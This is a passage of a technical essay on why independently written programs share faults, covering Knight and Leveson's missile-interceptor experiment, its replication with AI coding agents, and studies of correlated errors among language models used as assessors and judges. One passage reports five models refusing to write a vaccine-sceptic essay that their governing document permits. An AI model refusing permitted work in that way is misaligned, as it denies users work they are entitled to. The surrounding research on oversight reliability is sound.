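The corrected specification also did not eliminate shared faults. Thirteen kinds of fault still occurred in two or more of the Hong Kong programs, and Cai and colleagues classed all of them as design or implementation faults. The most widespread, in 13 of the 34 programs, was a mistake in setting the display mode. The specification had stated the display procedure clearly, and the researchers suspected that programmers had overlooked this part of the work because it seemed easy and unimportant.

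## The case that hard problems cause them, however clear the wording

The Hong Kong teams worked from a corrected specification and still shared thirteen kinds of fault, so unclear wording can't be the only reason separate programmers make the same mistakes. The rival explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard, and people working separately make mistakes in those same parts. Knight and Leveson suspected this when they designed their experiment. When they asked their programmers which parts of the task were most difficult, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

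### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

The Launch Interceptor Program decides whether to fire at an incoming missile. It receives up to 100 radar points and tests fifteen conditions on them, such as whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the fifteen answers according to settings supplied with the data. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results, and the last is the launch decision.

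Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal and tested it themselves. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 random cases for each program's entry test, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. In 1984 they ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

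The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The result was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level.

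Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than these totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all the same 323. If the two had failed independently at their measured rates, they would have been expected to fail together on 0.3 inputs. The two programmers had different teachers. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

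### Why Knight and Leveson cleared the specification

The Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in a three-version experiment and had found unexpected ambiguities. Knight and Leveson rewrote the requirements to remove them, and their students asked only a few questions about the new text. Because of this preparation and the subtlety of the common faults, the researchers thought the text had not caused those faults.

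The earlier trial is good evidence that the text was clearer than most, although it could only remove ambiguities somebody had noticed. The small number of questions is weaker evidence, because a programmer who is confident in a wrong reading has no reason to ask. Bishop was noncommittal in his review, writing only that the specification "was claimed not to affect the outcome".

The faults themselves provide a better argument. One example is the 180-degree fault, in which programmers overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. None of the fifteen conditions is explicitly about whether points lie on a line. Programmers probably had to consider this while working out something else, such as a circle through three points, which doesn't exist if the points are in line. Clearer wording of the conditions would not have helped with a step that the programmers had introduced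 themselves.

### The same mistake and the same failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Brilliant and colleagues traced the failures back to the code and found equivalent logical errors, as well as different errors that caused failures on the same inputs. They took the equivalent errors as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They concluded that minor changes to how the programmers worked would not have reduced the correlated failures much.

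Programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The four programs that compared cosines instead of angles each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, yet this fault made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs in a million. The rest of each program presumably affected which borderline cases it got wrong. By contrast, the 180-degree fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed on every input where the second did.

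Knight and Leveson were at first puzzled by the opposite pattern, in which seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, caused failures on the same inputs. They came to think that the faults were linked by what each program was computing along the path it followed for that input, rather than by the faulty statements.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study with Paul Ammann that shows how specific the difficult inputs can be. Knight and Ammann took a program with a known fault, varied two of the radar coordinates in small steps, held everything else fixed and plotted where the output was wrong. In both published examples, the program was wrong everywhere inside a solid region, but one region was far smaller than the other. They could map the larger in steps of 0.2 but needed steps of a millionth for the smaller,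 although each coordinate could range from −40 to 40. A tester who didn't know about the smaller region would be unlikely to hit it by chance.

### How error masking works

Error masking, in which one true condition hides a mistake about another, can make unrelated faults coincide far more often than the baseline, and Bishop calculated by how much. Suppose the correct output is "yes" if any of several conditions holds and "no" otherwise. Two programs sometimes treat a false condition as true, independently of each other, with probabilities a and b. These errors change the output only when every condition is false, which happens with probability P₀.

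The first program therefore fails with probability aP₀ and the second with probability bP₀, so the independence baseline for the pair is abP₀². But because both programs receive the same input, they fail together with probability abP₀, which exceeds the baseline by a factor of

abP₀ / abP₀² = 1/P₀

If "no" is the right answer on 2% of inputs, the two programs fail together 50 times as often as the baseline, whatever the values of a and b. Bishop worked this out after the follow-up to PODS revealed groups of fault pairs with almost the same degree of dependence. The faults in these pairs had little or nothing in common, but they all affected one output that depended on several conditions in this way.

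The Launch Interceptor problem is full of such logic. Each condition is true if at least one suitable set of points exists, and 100 radar points can give 98 sets of three. Bishop's analysis suggests that masking could raise coincident failures in this problem by a factor of ten or a hundred, and he thought the problem might be a "worst case". Since the 27 programs failed together about ten times as often as the baseline, masking may account for much of the total. It is a less convincing explanation for versions 8 and 20, which failed together about a thousand times as often as the baseline.

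Masking makes coincident failures weaker evidence of a common misunderstanding, whether of the text or of the problem. But other experiments found dependent failures with very little masking. NASA's aircraft-sensor problem left little room for masking, yet the average group of three programs still failed a quarter as often as a single program. Bishop attributes this mainly to near-identical faults, caused largely by misunderstanding the specification or not understanding the problem.

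### The objections from Los Angeles

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming. Knight and Leveson replied nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The critics pointed to their own six-language flight-control experiment, where only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted faults, not failures, so nobody could tell from the published figures whether the programs failed independently. They also noted that identical faults were much more common after acceptance, when two of the five further faults found in testing were a pair. These numbers are tiny, however. The NASA experiment was a better answer to the critics, because its teams used a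 method close to the one in Los Angeles, Kelly was one of the researchers, and the researchers again rejected independence.

Joseph objected that 200 test cases were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be adequate for life-critical software, but said the 200 cases were only an entry requirement for programs that the students had already tested. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was far lower than the 0.27 in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose.

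Joseph also thought it wrong to say that a group of programs had failed when most of its members gave different wrong answers, because a voter would find no majority and would not pass on a false result. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this is a weak defence for a system that has to keep running. The argument is stronger when an assessor is checking a designer's work, because two different wrong answers at least lead to an investigation.

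The critics' main complaint about the specification was that it was short, at 6 pages compared with 64 for the flight-control problem. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, and they quoted Avizienis's own team as concluding that part of it was "overspecified". None of the objections they quote identifies an ambiguous requirement in the Launch Interceptor document. Adding detail to prevent mistakes also carries a risk. An author who supplies the algorithm for a hard step may save every programmer from getting it wrong, but if the algorithm is wrong, every program will contain the error.

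### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Ron and colleagues gave five AI coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) Knight and Leveson's specification, the 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers. Using 23 underlying models and three programming languages, the agents made 69 attempts. An entry test of 200 cases was passed by 48 of them. Of the other 21, 12 did not produce the required program, 5 crashed and 4 gave a wrong answer. Unlike the students, the agents had no chance to correct a program that failed the entry test.

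On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 accounted for all 429 coincident failures, 3.7 times the expected number. That ratio understates how alike the programs were, because about three quarters of the expected coincidences involve one program that failed 10,469 times. Among programs in the same language, the ratio ranged from 17.5 for Python to 155.1 for Pascal.

Ron and colleagues also compared the failing programs two at a time and found that 121 of the 210 pairs had failed on exactly the same inputs. With 21 programs, that number is possible only if sixteen failed identically and two others matched each other. The published counts for each combination of languages show that four of the sixteen were in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust. All sixteen must have failed on the same 419 inputs, because those eight were the only Rust programs that failed,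 and they failed together on 419 inputs. The language and the agent evidently made no difference to how these sixteen programs failed. But the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex never failed, so the problem was not equally hard for every agent.

Voting helped in spite of this. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a majority vote. The improvement looks smaller without the worst program, because the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. No failures occurred in 11,844 of the groups, but 10,296 of these contained at least two faultless programs and would have been right whatever the third one did. Of the 7,000 groups with two or three faulty members, 1,548, or 22%, never failed. Every group that included two of the sixteen similar programs failed on all 419 inputs.

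### Two circles around the same triangle

Condition 9 is true if the data include three points, a set number of places apart in the list, that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. Condition 14 uses the same test as one of its two parts. The sixteen faulty programs all used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

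The points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) form a triangle with sides of 8, √20 and √20 (about 4.47). Its circumcircle has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5. A smaller circle, with its centre at (4, 0) and a radius of 4, also contains all three points. It passes through the first two, and the third is inside it, 2 from the centre.

If the permitted radius is 4.5, the points fit and do not satisfy condition 9. The faulty program compares 5 with 4.5, so it treats the points as not fitting and reports that the condition is true. It makes this error for any permitted radius from 4 up to 5. The range widens as the triangle flattens. With the third point at (4, 1), the circumcircle's radius is 8.5 but the smallest circle still has a radius of 4.

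The "at least one set" logic hides even an error this large most of the time. If any other three points in the list really are too spread out, condition 9 is true and the faulty program gives the right answer. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Masking may also explain why Ron and colleagues report the circle fault only in conditions 9 and 14, even though condition 2 applies the same test to consecutive points in almost the same words. When condition 9 applies, condition 2 always covers more sets of three points, so a wrong answer about one of them is more likely to stay hidden.

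Knight and Ammann proposed running the program again with the radar points moved very slightly, a check that doesn't require a second reader. In their trials on the student programs, larger movements more often got the input out of the failure region, but the results varied widely by fault. This suits faults that appear only at a boundary. It would not help with the triangle above, because the faulty program still gives the wrong answer if each point moves by 0.1.

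### An angle measured in either direction

The ambiguity that Ron and colleagues identified concerns conditions 3 and 10, which are true if three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. Three points form an interior angle θ and, measured the other way round, an angle of 2π − θ. According to the glossary in Knight and Leveson's specification, which mentions both directions, either "can be used in this problem".

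That is true in exact arithmetic, because θ is less than π − ε exactly when 2π − θ is greater than π + ε. But every program had to use a comparison function limited to six significant digits. Suppose ε is 3 and the interior angle is 0.141591 radians, or about 8 degrees.

| Angle used | Value | Limit | The two at six digits | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 0.141591 | π − 3 = 0.1415927 | 0.141591 and 0.141593 | True |
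| Measured the other way | 6.1415943 | π + 3 = 6.1415927 | 6.14159 and 6.14159 | False |

Six digits are enough to tell the small numbers apart but not the large ones. The failing programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used the second method.

"Ambiguity" slightly understates the flaw in this specification. Its author had noticed two ways to measure the angle and expressly allowed both, apparently without realising that they could give different results. The Gemini programs did not misread anything. They failed only in the sense that their results differed from those of a reference program that used the other permitted method. A clarification that named one direction would still help, but an assessor who simply asked whether both were allowed might have received the same wrong assurance.

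This also distinguishes two similar faults. The students who compared cosines failed because of the same six-digit rule, but nobody had told them that comparing cosines would work. One can therefore consistently blame the specification for the angle fault and the programmers for the cosine fault.

### Telling a misreading from a mistake

Ron and colleagues give two explanations for their results, one blaming the specification and the other the implementation, that are hard to reconcile. In their introduction they write that "most of the errors can be traced back to weaknesses in the specification", and their conclusion is similar. But in the detailed analysis they call the circle fault an "implementation mistake" and attribute most of the faults in the remaining conditions to "concrete implementation errors rather than specification mistakes". Elsewhere they refer to "difficult or ambiguous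 parts of the specification", a phrase that covers both explanations.

Their own numbers fit the detailed analysis better. The sixteen programs with the circle fault account for 419 of the 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, so at most ten of these coincident failures can be due solely to anything else, including the angles. At most two programs had the angle fault, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote one program in each language and the Rust programs failed only on the circle conditions. The specification can be the main cause only if the circle requirement counts as a weakness in it.

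The wording of that requirement gives little support for counting it. Points "within or on" a circle may lie inside it, but the circumcircle passes through all three. One of the faulty programs, written in Pascal by Claude Sonnet 4.5, also suggests that the agent understood this but used the wrong formula. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle, then calculates the circumcircle. The first check would be pointless if the agent meant to test only the circumcircle, because no two points on a circle can be further apart than its diameter. It makes sense as part of an attempt to find out whether the points fit inside the permitted circle.

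A direct way to settle such cases is to give the designer a small example and ask what the requirement demands, without mentioning the program. For the triangle, the question would be whether a circle of radius 4.5 can contain the three points. A designer who says yes has read the requirement correctly, but the program doesn't do what they intended. If the designer says no, asking why would show whether they misread the requirement as putting all three points on the circle or made a mistake in geometry and thought no smaller circle exists. Ron and colleagues classified the faults by comparing the code with the specification and the reference program, which can't always distinguish these cases.

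Reading the other requirements in this way suggests that at least one fault belongs in a different group.

| Condition | Fault | What the specification's author wrote | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 14 | Used the circumcircle | The points may be within or on the circle | Mistake in geometry |
| 3 and 10 | Used the other angle | Either direction is allowed | Error in the specification |
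| 7 | Measured distance to a segment | Distance from "the line joining" two points | Possibly a misreading |
| 8, 12 and 13 | Left out a check on whether the condition applies | The condition is not met with fewer than three points | Oversight |
| 2 | Used a wrong formula for the circumcircle's radius | The points may be within or on the circle | Mistake in geometry |

Ron and colleagues class the fault in condition 7 as an implementation error, because the requirement specifies the distance to an infinite line and the program measured the distance to the segment between its two defining points. But in everyday English, "the line joining" two points can easily mean the segment, and the glossary defines "ray" but not "line". Suppose the two points are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a third is at (10, 1). The third point is 1 from the infinite line but about 6.1 from the segment, so with a limit of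 3, the two readings give opposite answers. Of all the faults in the study, this one looks most like a misreading, though the programs that had it contributed little to the coincident failures.

Neither experiment can show how much a different text would have changed the results, because everyone in both worked from essentially the same document. Measuring that would take an experiment that varied the wording but kept the problem the same. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study of how much a shared specification contributes to common mistakes. The corrected NASA specification used in Hong Kong comes closest, but too much else had changed by then. With AI agents, researchers could now run the comparison cheaply. One group could receive the circle requirement with its meaning spelled out, and another could receive the original sentence with a warning that the circumcircle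 is not always the smallest. If only the warning helped, the geometry would be the source of the mistakes.

In the meantime, an assessor can guard against the circle fault without changing the text by working out the expected value with a different method. For the triangle, the assessor need only put the centre of a circle halfway along the longest side and measure the distance to each point. The distances are 4, 4 and 2, so the points fit within a radius of 4.5, and a test with that expected value fails every program that relies on the circumcircle.

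## The case that different AI models read the same text differently

Using an assessor model trained by a different company is easier than devising a second way to work out every expected value. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers already have a separate model grade a model's output, to avoid the bias of models towards their own answers. The argument for doing the same with specifications is that each company chooses its own training text and its own way of teaching a model to follow instructions, so models from different companies should often resolve an ambiguity differently. If the designer misreads the valve requirement, the assessor may read it correctly, and the test will fail. In Littlewood and Miller's model, the covariance between the two kinds of reader would be low.

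The opposing argument is that these models have learned from much the same text. Developers all use large parts of the public internet, where a phrase often has one usual meaning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, lists overlapping training data as one possible reason why models from different developers make similar errors, along with similar training on human feedback and similar internal design.

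Both arguments could be right about different sentences. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or delete every repeated number and return 1, 3, 5. Programmers usually mean that one copy should be kept, so if the person writing the requirement wants every repeated number deleted, models from every developer might make the same mistake. Models seem more likely to disagree about a requirement to return items "filtered by" a threshold, because a program could keep the items above the threshold or the ones below it.

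### How often different models' programs fail together

In a much larger experiment than the interceptor one, Nogueira and colleagues tested how independently AI-written programs fail. They had twelve models from six developers solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style, which made 900 programs per problem across all models. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% were fully correct. The remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other, and these programs show whether failures coincide.

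To compare two programs, the researchers counted the tests that both failed. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the independence baseline is F₁F₂/T shared failures. The co-failure score Z measures how far the observed number, O, is from that baseline, in standard deviations:

Z = (O − F₁F₂/T) / s, where s² = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))

Suppose there are ten tests and each program fails three. The baseline is 0.9 shared failures, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the programs share one failure, Z is 0.14, close to the 0 expected if they fail independently. If they share all three, Z is 3.

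With T tests, the score cannot exceed √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests, so if the researchers used all ten for each pair, the average score of 2.04 was about two thirds of the maximum. On tests of boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.39. Failures coincided more on these tests, but part of the difference in scores arose because each problem had about twice as many boundary tests as ordinary ones, which raises the maximum to about 4.4.

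Pairs of programs by the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than pairs by different models, and 0.78 higher on boundary cases. But choosing models from different developers does not guarantee a low score. Anthropic's Claude 3.0 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 scored 2.40 together, above the overall average, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.80. Programs by different models looked much less alike than programs by one model but still tended to fail the same tests, so how different the code looks is a poor guide to how independent two programs are.

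Nogueira and colleagues also measured the gain from majority voting as a fraction of the gain expected if programs failed independently. Suppose three programs are each fully correct on 80% of problems, and voting would raise this to 90% if their failures were independent. If voting actually raises it to 84%, the fraction is 4 points out of 10, or 0.4. In the experiment, the fraction was 0.27 for three programs from one model and 0.44 for three from mixed models. With five programs, it was 0.24 and 0.44 respectively.

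Mixing models therefore helped, but it achieved less than half of the possible gain. A group counted as mixed if it contained at least two different models, even if both came from one developer, so groups with models from three developers might do somewhat better. Voting is also a harsher test than checking, where a single disagreement is enough to prompt an investigation.

These figures measure shared error with most of the ambiguity removed. The researchers chose contest problems because they have precise wording and one correct behaviour, and they excluded six that allowed several valid outputs. They argue that this is the best case for independence, since programs that fail together on clear, self-contained problems are unlikely to fail independently in a real project. That may be true of reasoning mistakes, but not necessarily of misreadings. Models may differ most on ambiguous sentences,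 which the human teams in PODS often interpreted in different ways.

The researchers also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand, and none of the common causes they describe is clearly a misreading. Many programs used algorithms too slow for large inputs, and others ran out of memory. In one problem about which values in a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of its layout. Counting shared failures would partly miss a common mistake like this one. The study left out the largest models, so it provides little evidence of how the strongest ones would behave.

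### The same tasks with ambiguous wording

Yang and colleagues varied the wording while keeping each task and its tests the same. They started with 1,304 short programming tasks from two collections, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. An AI model rewrote each requirement in four ways, making a word, the grammar or a phrase ambiguous, or leaving out a detail. Experts checked all the rewritten requirements for 328 tasks. Six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 then wrote five programs for each version.

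Ambiguous wording lowered the share of programs that passed every test by 7.2 percentage points on average. Much of that drop comes from GPT-4, which lost between 27 and 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks for every kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10 there. Because GPT-4's loss varied so little with the wording, it may have another cause, such as the format of GPT-4's answers.

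The researchers measured disagreement with a conflict rate. Two programs conflict if one passes at least one test that the other fails. The single-model rates in the table are averages over the five models that Yang and colleagues list.

| Tasks | One model, clear text | One model, ambiguous text | Several models, clear text | Several models, ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164) | 13.5% | 25.5% | 30.6% | 36.5% |
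| BigCodeBench, checked by experts (164) | 23.9% | 31.5% | 51.0% | 57.3% |
| BigCodeBench, other tasks (976) | 25.3% | 33.3% | 54.3% | 58.6% |

Programs from several models conflicted more often than programs from one model. Most of those conflicts also occurred with clear text, so they probably reflect differences in programming ability more than differences in reading. The result is therefore weaker support for using a different model as the assessor than it seems.

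The increase in conflict caused by ambiguity is more informative, and it was no larger between models than within one. Programs from several models had less room for an increase because so many already conflicted on clear text, but as a share of the pairs that didn't, the increase was still 8% to 13%, compared with 10% to 14% for programs from one model. If each developer's models had their own settled reading of an ambiguous sentence, ambiguity should have added far more conflict between models than within them. Instead, the same model often gave different answers when asked again. Running the designer's own model several times may therefore reveal an ambiguity about as well as bringing in another developer's model.

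The conflict rate can't show which reading a program followed. If the author wanted every repeated number deleted and all the models kept one copy of each, their programs could fail the same tests and never conflict. Two programs that follow the same reading can also conflict because one has a coding error.

Different models could easily misread some of the rewritten requirements in the same way. In one, the task is to compute "the product of the digits" of a number, and Yang and colleagues list multiplying only the odd digits as a possible reading. For 3526, that gives 15 instead of 180. Few readers would think of that reading, so if the author did want only the odd digits, models from different developers would probably all multiply every digit and agree on 180. Models are most likely to share a default when a requirement leaves out a detail like this, but the published conflict rates between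 models combine all four kinds of ambiguity.

Asking a model whether a requirement was ambiguous was a poor substitute for comparing programs. Claude 3.5 recognised nearly every ambiguous requirement, but only about half of the requirements it called ambiguous were. The test included one clear version of each ambiguous requirement, so a model that called everything ambiguous would get about the same result.

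### When flawed requirements affect models differently

*On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) tests flaws more like those in ordinary project documents. A requirement smell is wording that may cause problems, such as a vague verb or a passive sentence that doesn't name who acts. The researchers took 74 requirements for four simple games and wrote five versions of each game's specification, with progressively more smells. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote five Java programs from every version.

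One of their changes created two possible readings by omitting an exception. The original requirement for a dice game was to triple a 2 and halve any even number other than 2. Without the exception, a program could triple a 2 to 6 and stop, or go on to halve the 6 to 3. Another change reduced the rule that the player with the most points wins to "one player shall be the winner". Most readers would still choose the player with the most points, so a shared default can also lead everyone to the intended reading.

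More smells generally went with lower pass rates, but the two models' rates did not always fall in the same games. In the dice game, DeepSeek-V3's average pass rate fell from 88.0% to 77.6%, while GPT-4o's moved between 74.4% and 80.0% without a clear trend. In the card game Scopa, GPT-4o's rate fell from 72.5% to 57.5%, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed between 81.3% and 90.0%. Both models' rates fell in Snake.

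This pattern fits the idea that different models have trouble with different requirements, but it is weak evidence. None of the trends was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for 15 comparisons, and none could have been, because five pass rates will steadily rise or fall by chance one time in 60 (a probability of 0.017) and the corrected threshold was 0.0033. The published comparison also doesn't show whether the two models failed the same requirements or chose the same readings. The researchers did record every model's result on each requirement, so they could at least count shared failures.

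### The same wrong answer to a factual question

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from a collection called HELM. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a comparison of 349 models, run by the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

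Sharing a developer explained only a small part of this agreement. It was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points on HELM and about 7 on the Hugging Face data. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 extra points. Two models from different developers, Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

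Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are right. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 70%, the measure is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Goel and colleagues also account for the probability each model assigns to each option.

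Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but they compared each strong model with all the others, many of which were weak. Errors in the answer keys may have contributed to Goel and colleagues' trend. If a key marks the wrong option as correct, accurate models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

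Errors that models share also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. The overestimate tended to be larger for models from the judge's own developer, but it also occurred with others. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A team choosing an assessor should therefore measure how similar the assessor's errors are to the designer's, instead of assuming that models from different developers make different errors.

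None of these results shows that the models misread anything. Two models may understand a history question and share a false belief about the answer. Correlated forecasting errors are even weaker evidence of misreading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But two forecasters who correctly gave heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin would also have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on each toss.

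### Three judges of one document

The most direct comparison of how AI models read the same text uses OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and protecting the user's business. Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then each received the whole Model Spec and judged whether the answers complied with it.

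Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the 5,000 answers. They would have agreed on 51% to 54% by chance, given how often each judge found a problem. The researchers examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the document rather than oversights.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The OpenAI model supplied one that contained no false statements. The judge o3 accepted it, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately leaving out established theories violated the document's requirement of factual accuracy. The two judges assessed the same answer against the same text but disagreed about whether accuracy covers omissions.

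This is good evidence that models from different developers can interpret the same text differently. It is less clear how much the developer matters, because the figures don't measure how often two judges from the same developer would disagree, or how often one judge would give a different answer if asked again. The requests were also deliberately difficult, so judges probably disagree less often about ordinary requirements.

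Taking a majority vote among the judges hid many of their objections. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, the majority found fault with all five answers 9.7% of the time. When an objection from any one judge was enough, the figure rose to 49.4%, though some of those extra objections were surely mistaken.

The five OpenAI models also sometimes broke the rules together, according to the judges. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the document tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. This resembles a shared misreading, but the refusals may have come from the models' training and not from how they would interpret the text. The researchers thought this instruction was in tension with the document's requirement of factual accuracy. Where all three judges approved an answer, the study can't show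 whether they were right or had misread the document in the same way, because the researchers did not establish the correct verdicts.

### Counting the readings themselves

The studies above measure shared errors, conflicts between programs or disagreements between judges, but none measures how often models from different developers choose the same unintended reading. Measuring this would require ambiguous requirements whose authors have said what they meant, a list of the other reasonable readings, and an input that gives a different result under each reading. For the valve, that input would be the change of sensors partway through the five seconds. Researchers could then ask models from several developers for the expected result, many times each, and count the answers that match each reading. Asking for the result on a small example, rather than for a whole program, would keep most coding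 mistakes out of the count.

Pass rates alone would not be enough. For example, suppose a requirement has one unintended reading, and developers A and B each have a model that responds to it many times.

| A's answers that follow the unintended reading | B's answers that follow it | Average error | Both wrong | A and B disagree | Two answers from A disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 18% | 18% |
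| 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, both models have the same wrong default, and changing the developer doesn't help. In the middle row, they have opposite defaults, and B catches nine in ten of A's misreadings. In the bottom row, neither has a default, and a second answer from A is as useful as an answer from B. The last two rows have the same average error but very different rates of shared misreading. The conflict rates in Yang and colleagues' study, averaged over many tasks, look more like the bottom row than the middle one, but the average could hide many sentences of the other two types.

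*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong and measured how many models chose the most popular wrong answer to each. With nine wrong answers available, random choice would have put about 23% of the models on that answer. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions every model made the same mistake, while on others their answers were scattered. For a requirement with several unintended readings, a useful equivalent would be the share of misreadings that follow the most popular one.

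Yang and colleagues have published their ambiguous requirements and the models' raw output, so a first estimate might not require any new programs, though somebody would still have to work out which reading each program follows. A better estimate would use current models and requirements from real projects, because an ambiguity that an AI model inserted on purpose may be easier to notice than one an author wrote by accident.

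## Whether AI assessors repeat the designer's misreading

The models compared so far read the specification separately, but an AI assessor often sees the designer's program too. For example, a developer might ask a coding assistant for a function and then, in the same conversation, ask it to write tests for that function. The assistant can repeat its earlier error in two ways. It can interpret the specification as it did before, and would have made the same mistake without seeing the program, which we call common reading. It can also assume that what the program does is what the specification's author wanted, which we call copying.

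Suppose the designer's valve program restarts its five-second count whenever the pair of high sensors changes, which the requirement's author did not intend. An assessor who has only the requirement might independently misread it the same way and write a test that requires the same two sensors to stay high. An assessor who would have read the requirement correctly might instead see the restart in the code, assume it is deliberate and write a test that expects it. The program would pass either test despite the misreading.

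Let r be the chance that an assessor misreads a requirement as the designer did, and c the chance that an assessor who would have read it correctly copies the program's behaviour instead. When the designer has misread the requirement, an assessor without the code repeats the error with probability r. An assessor with the code repeats it with probability

r + (1 − r)c

Suppose c is 0.4. On a troublesome requirement with r = 0.6, showing the assessor the code raises the chance of a repeated error from 60% to 76%. On a plain requirement with r = 0.01, the chance rises from 1% to about 41%. Copying therefore does the most harm where the text is clear, because a separate reader would almost always have caught those errors.

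Hiding the program from the assessor takes almost no effort and prevents copying, but it has no effect on whether the assessor and designer independently misread the specification in the same way. Copying also spreads mistakes unrelated to the specification's wording, because an assessor who derives expected values from the code will approve a coding error as readily as a misreading.

An AI assessor may repeat a designer's misreading because it copies the misreading from the code or because it reads the specification the same way. An experiment can separate these causes by having the same assessor judge the same faulty programs with and without seeing their code. Any errors it repeats without seeing the code can't come from copying, and if it repeats more of them when it sees the code, a common reading of the specification can't explain the increase.

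### Tests written before and after seeing faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, ran most of this experiment. They used short Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Each task has a description, a reference program and reference tests. The five models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

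The models first wrote ten programs per task from the description. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output and failed no more than half of the reference tests. If several remained for a task, they kept only the one that failed the fewest tests, so that the fault would be hard to find.

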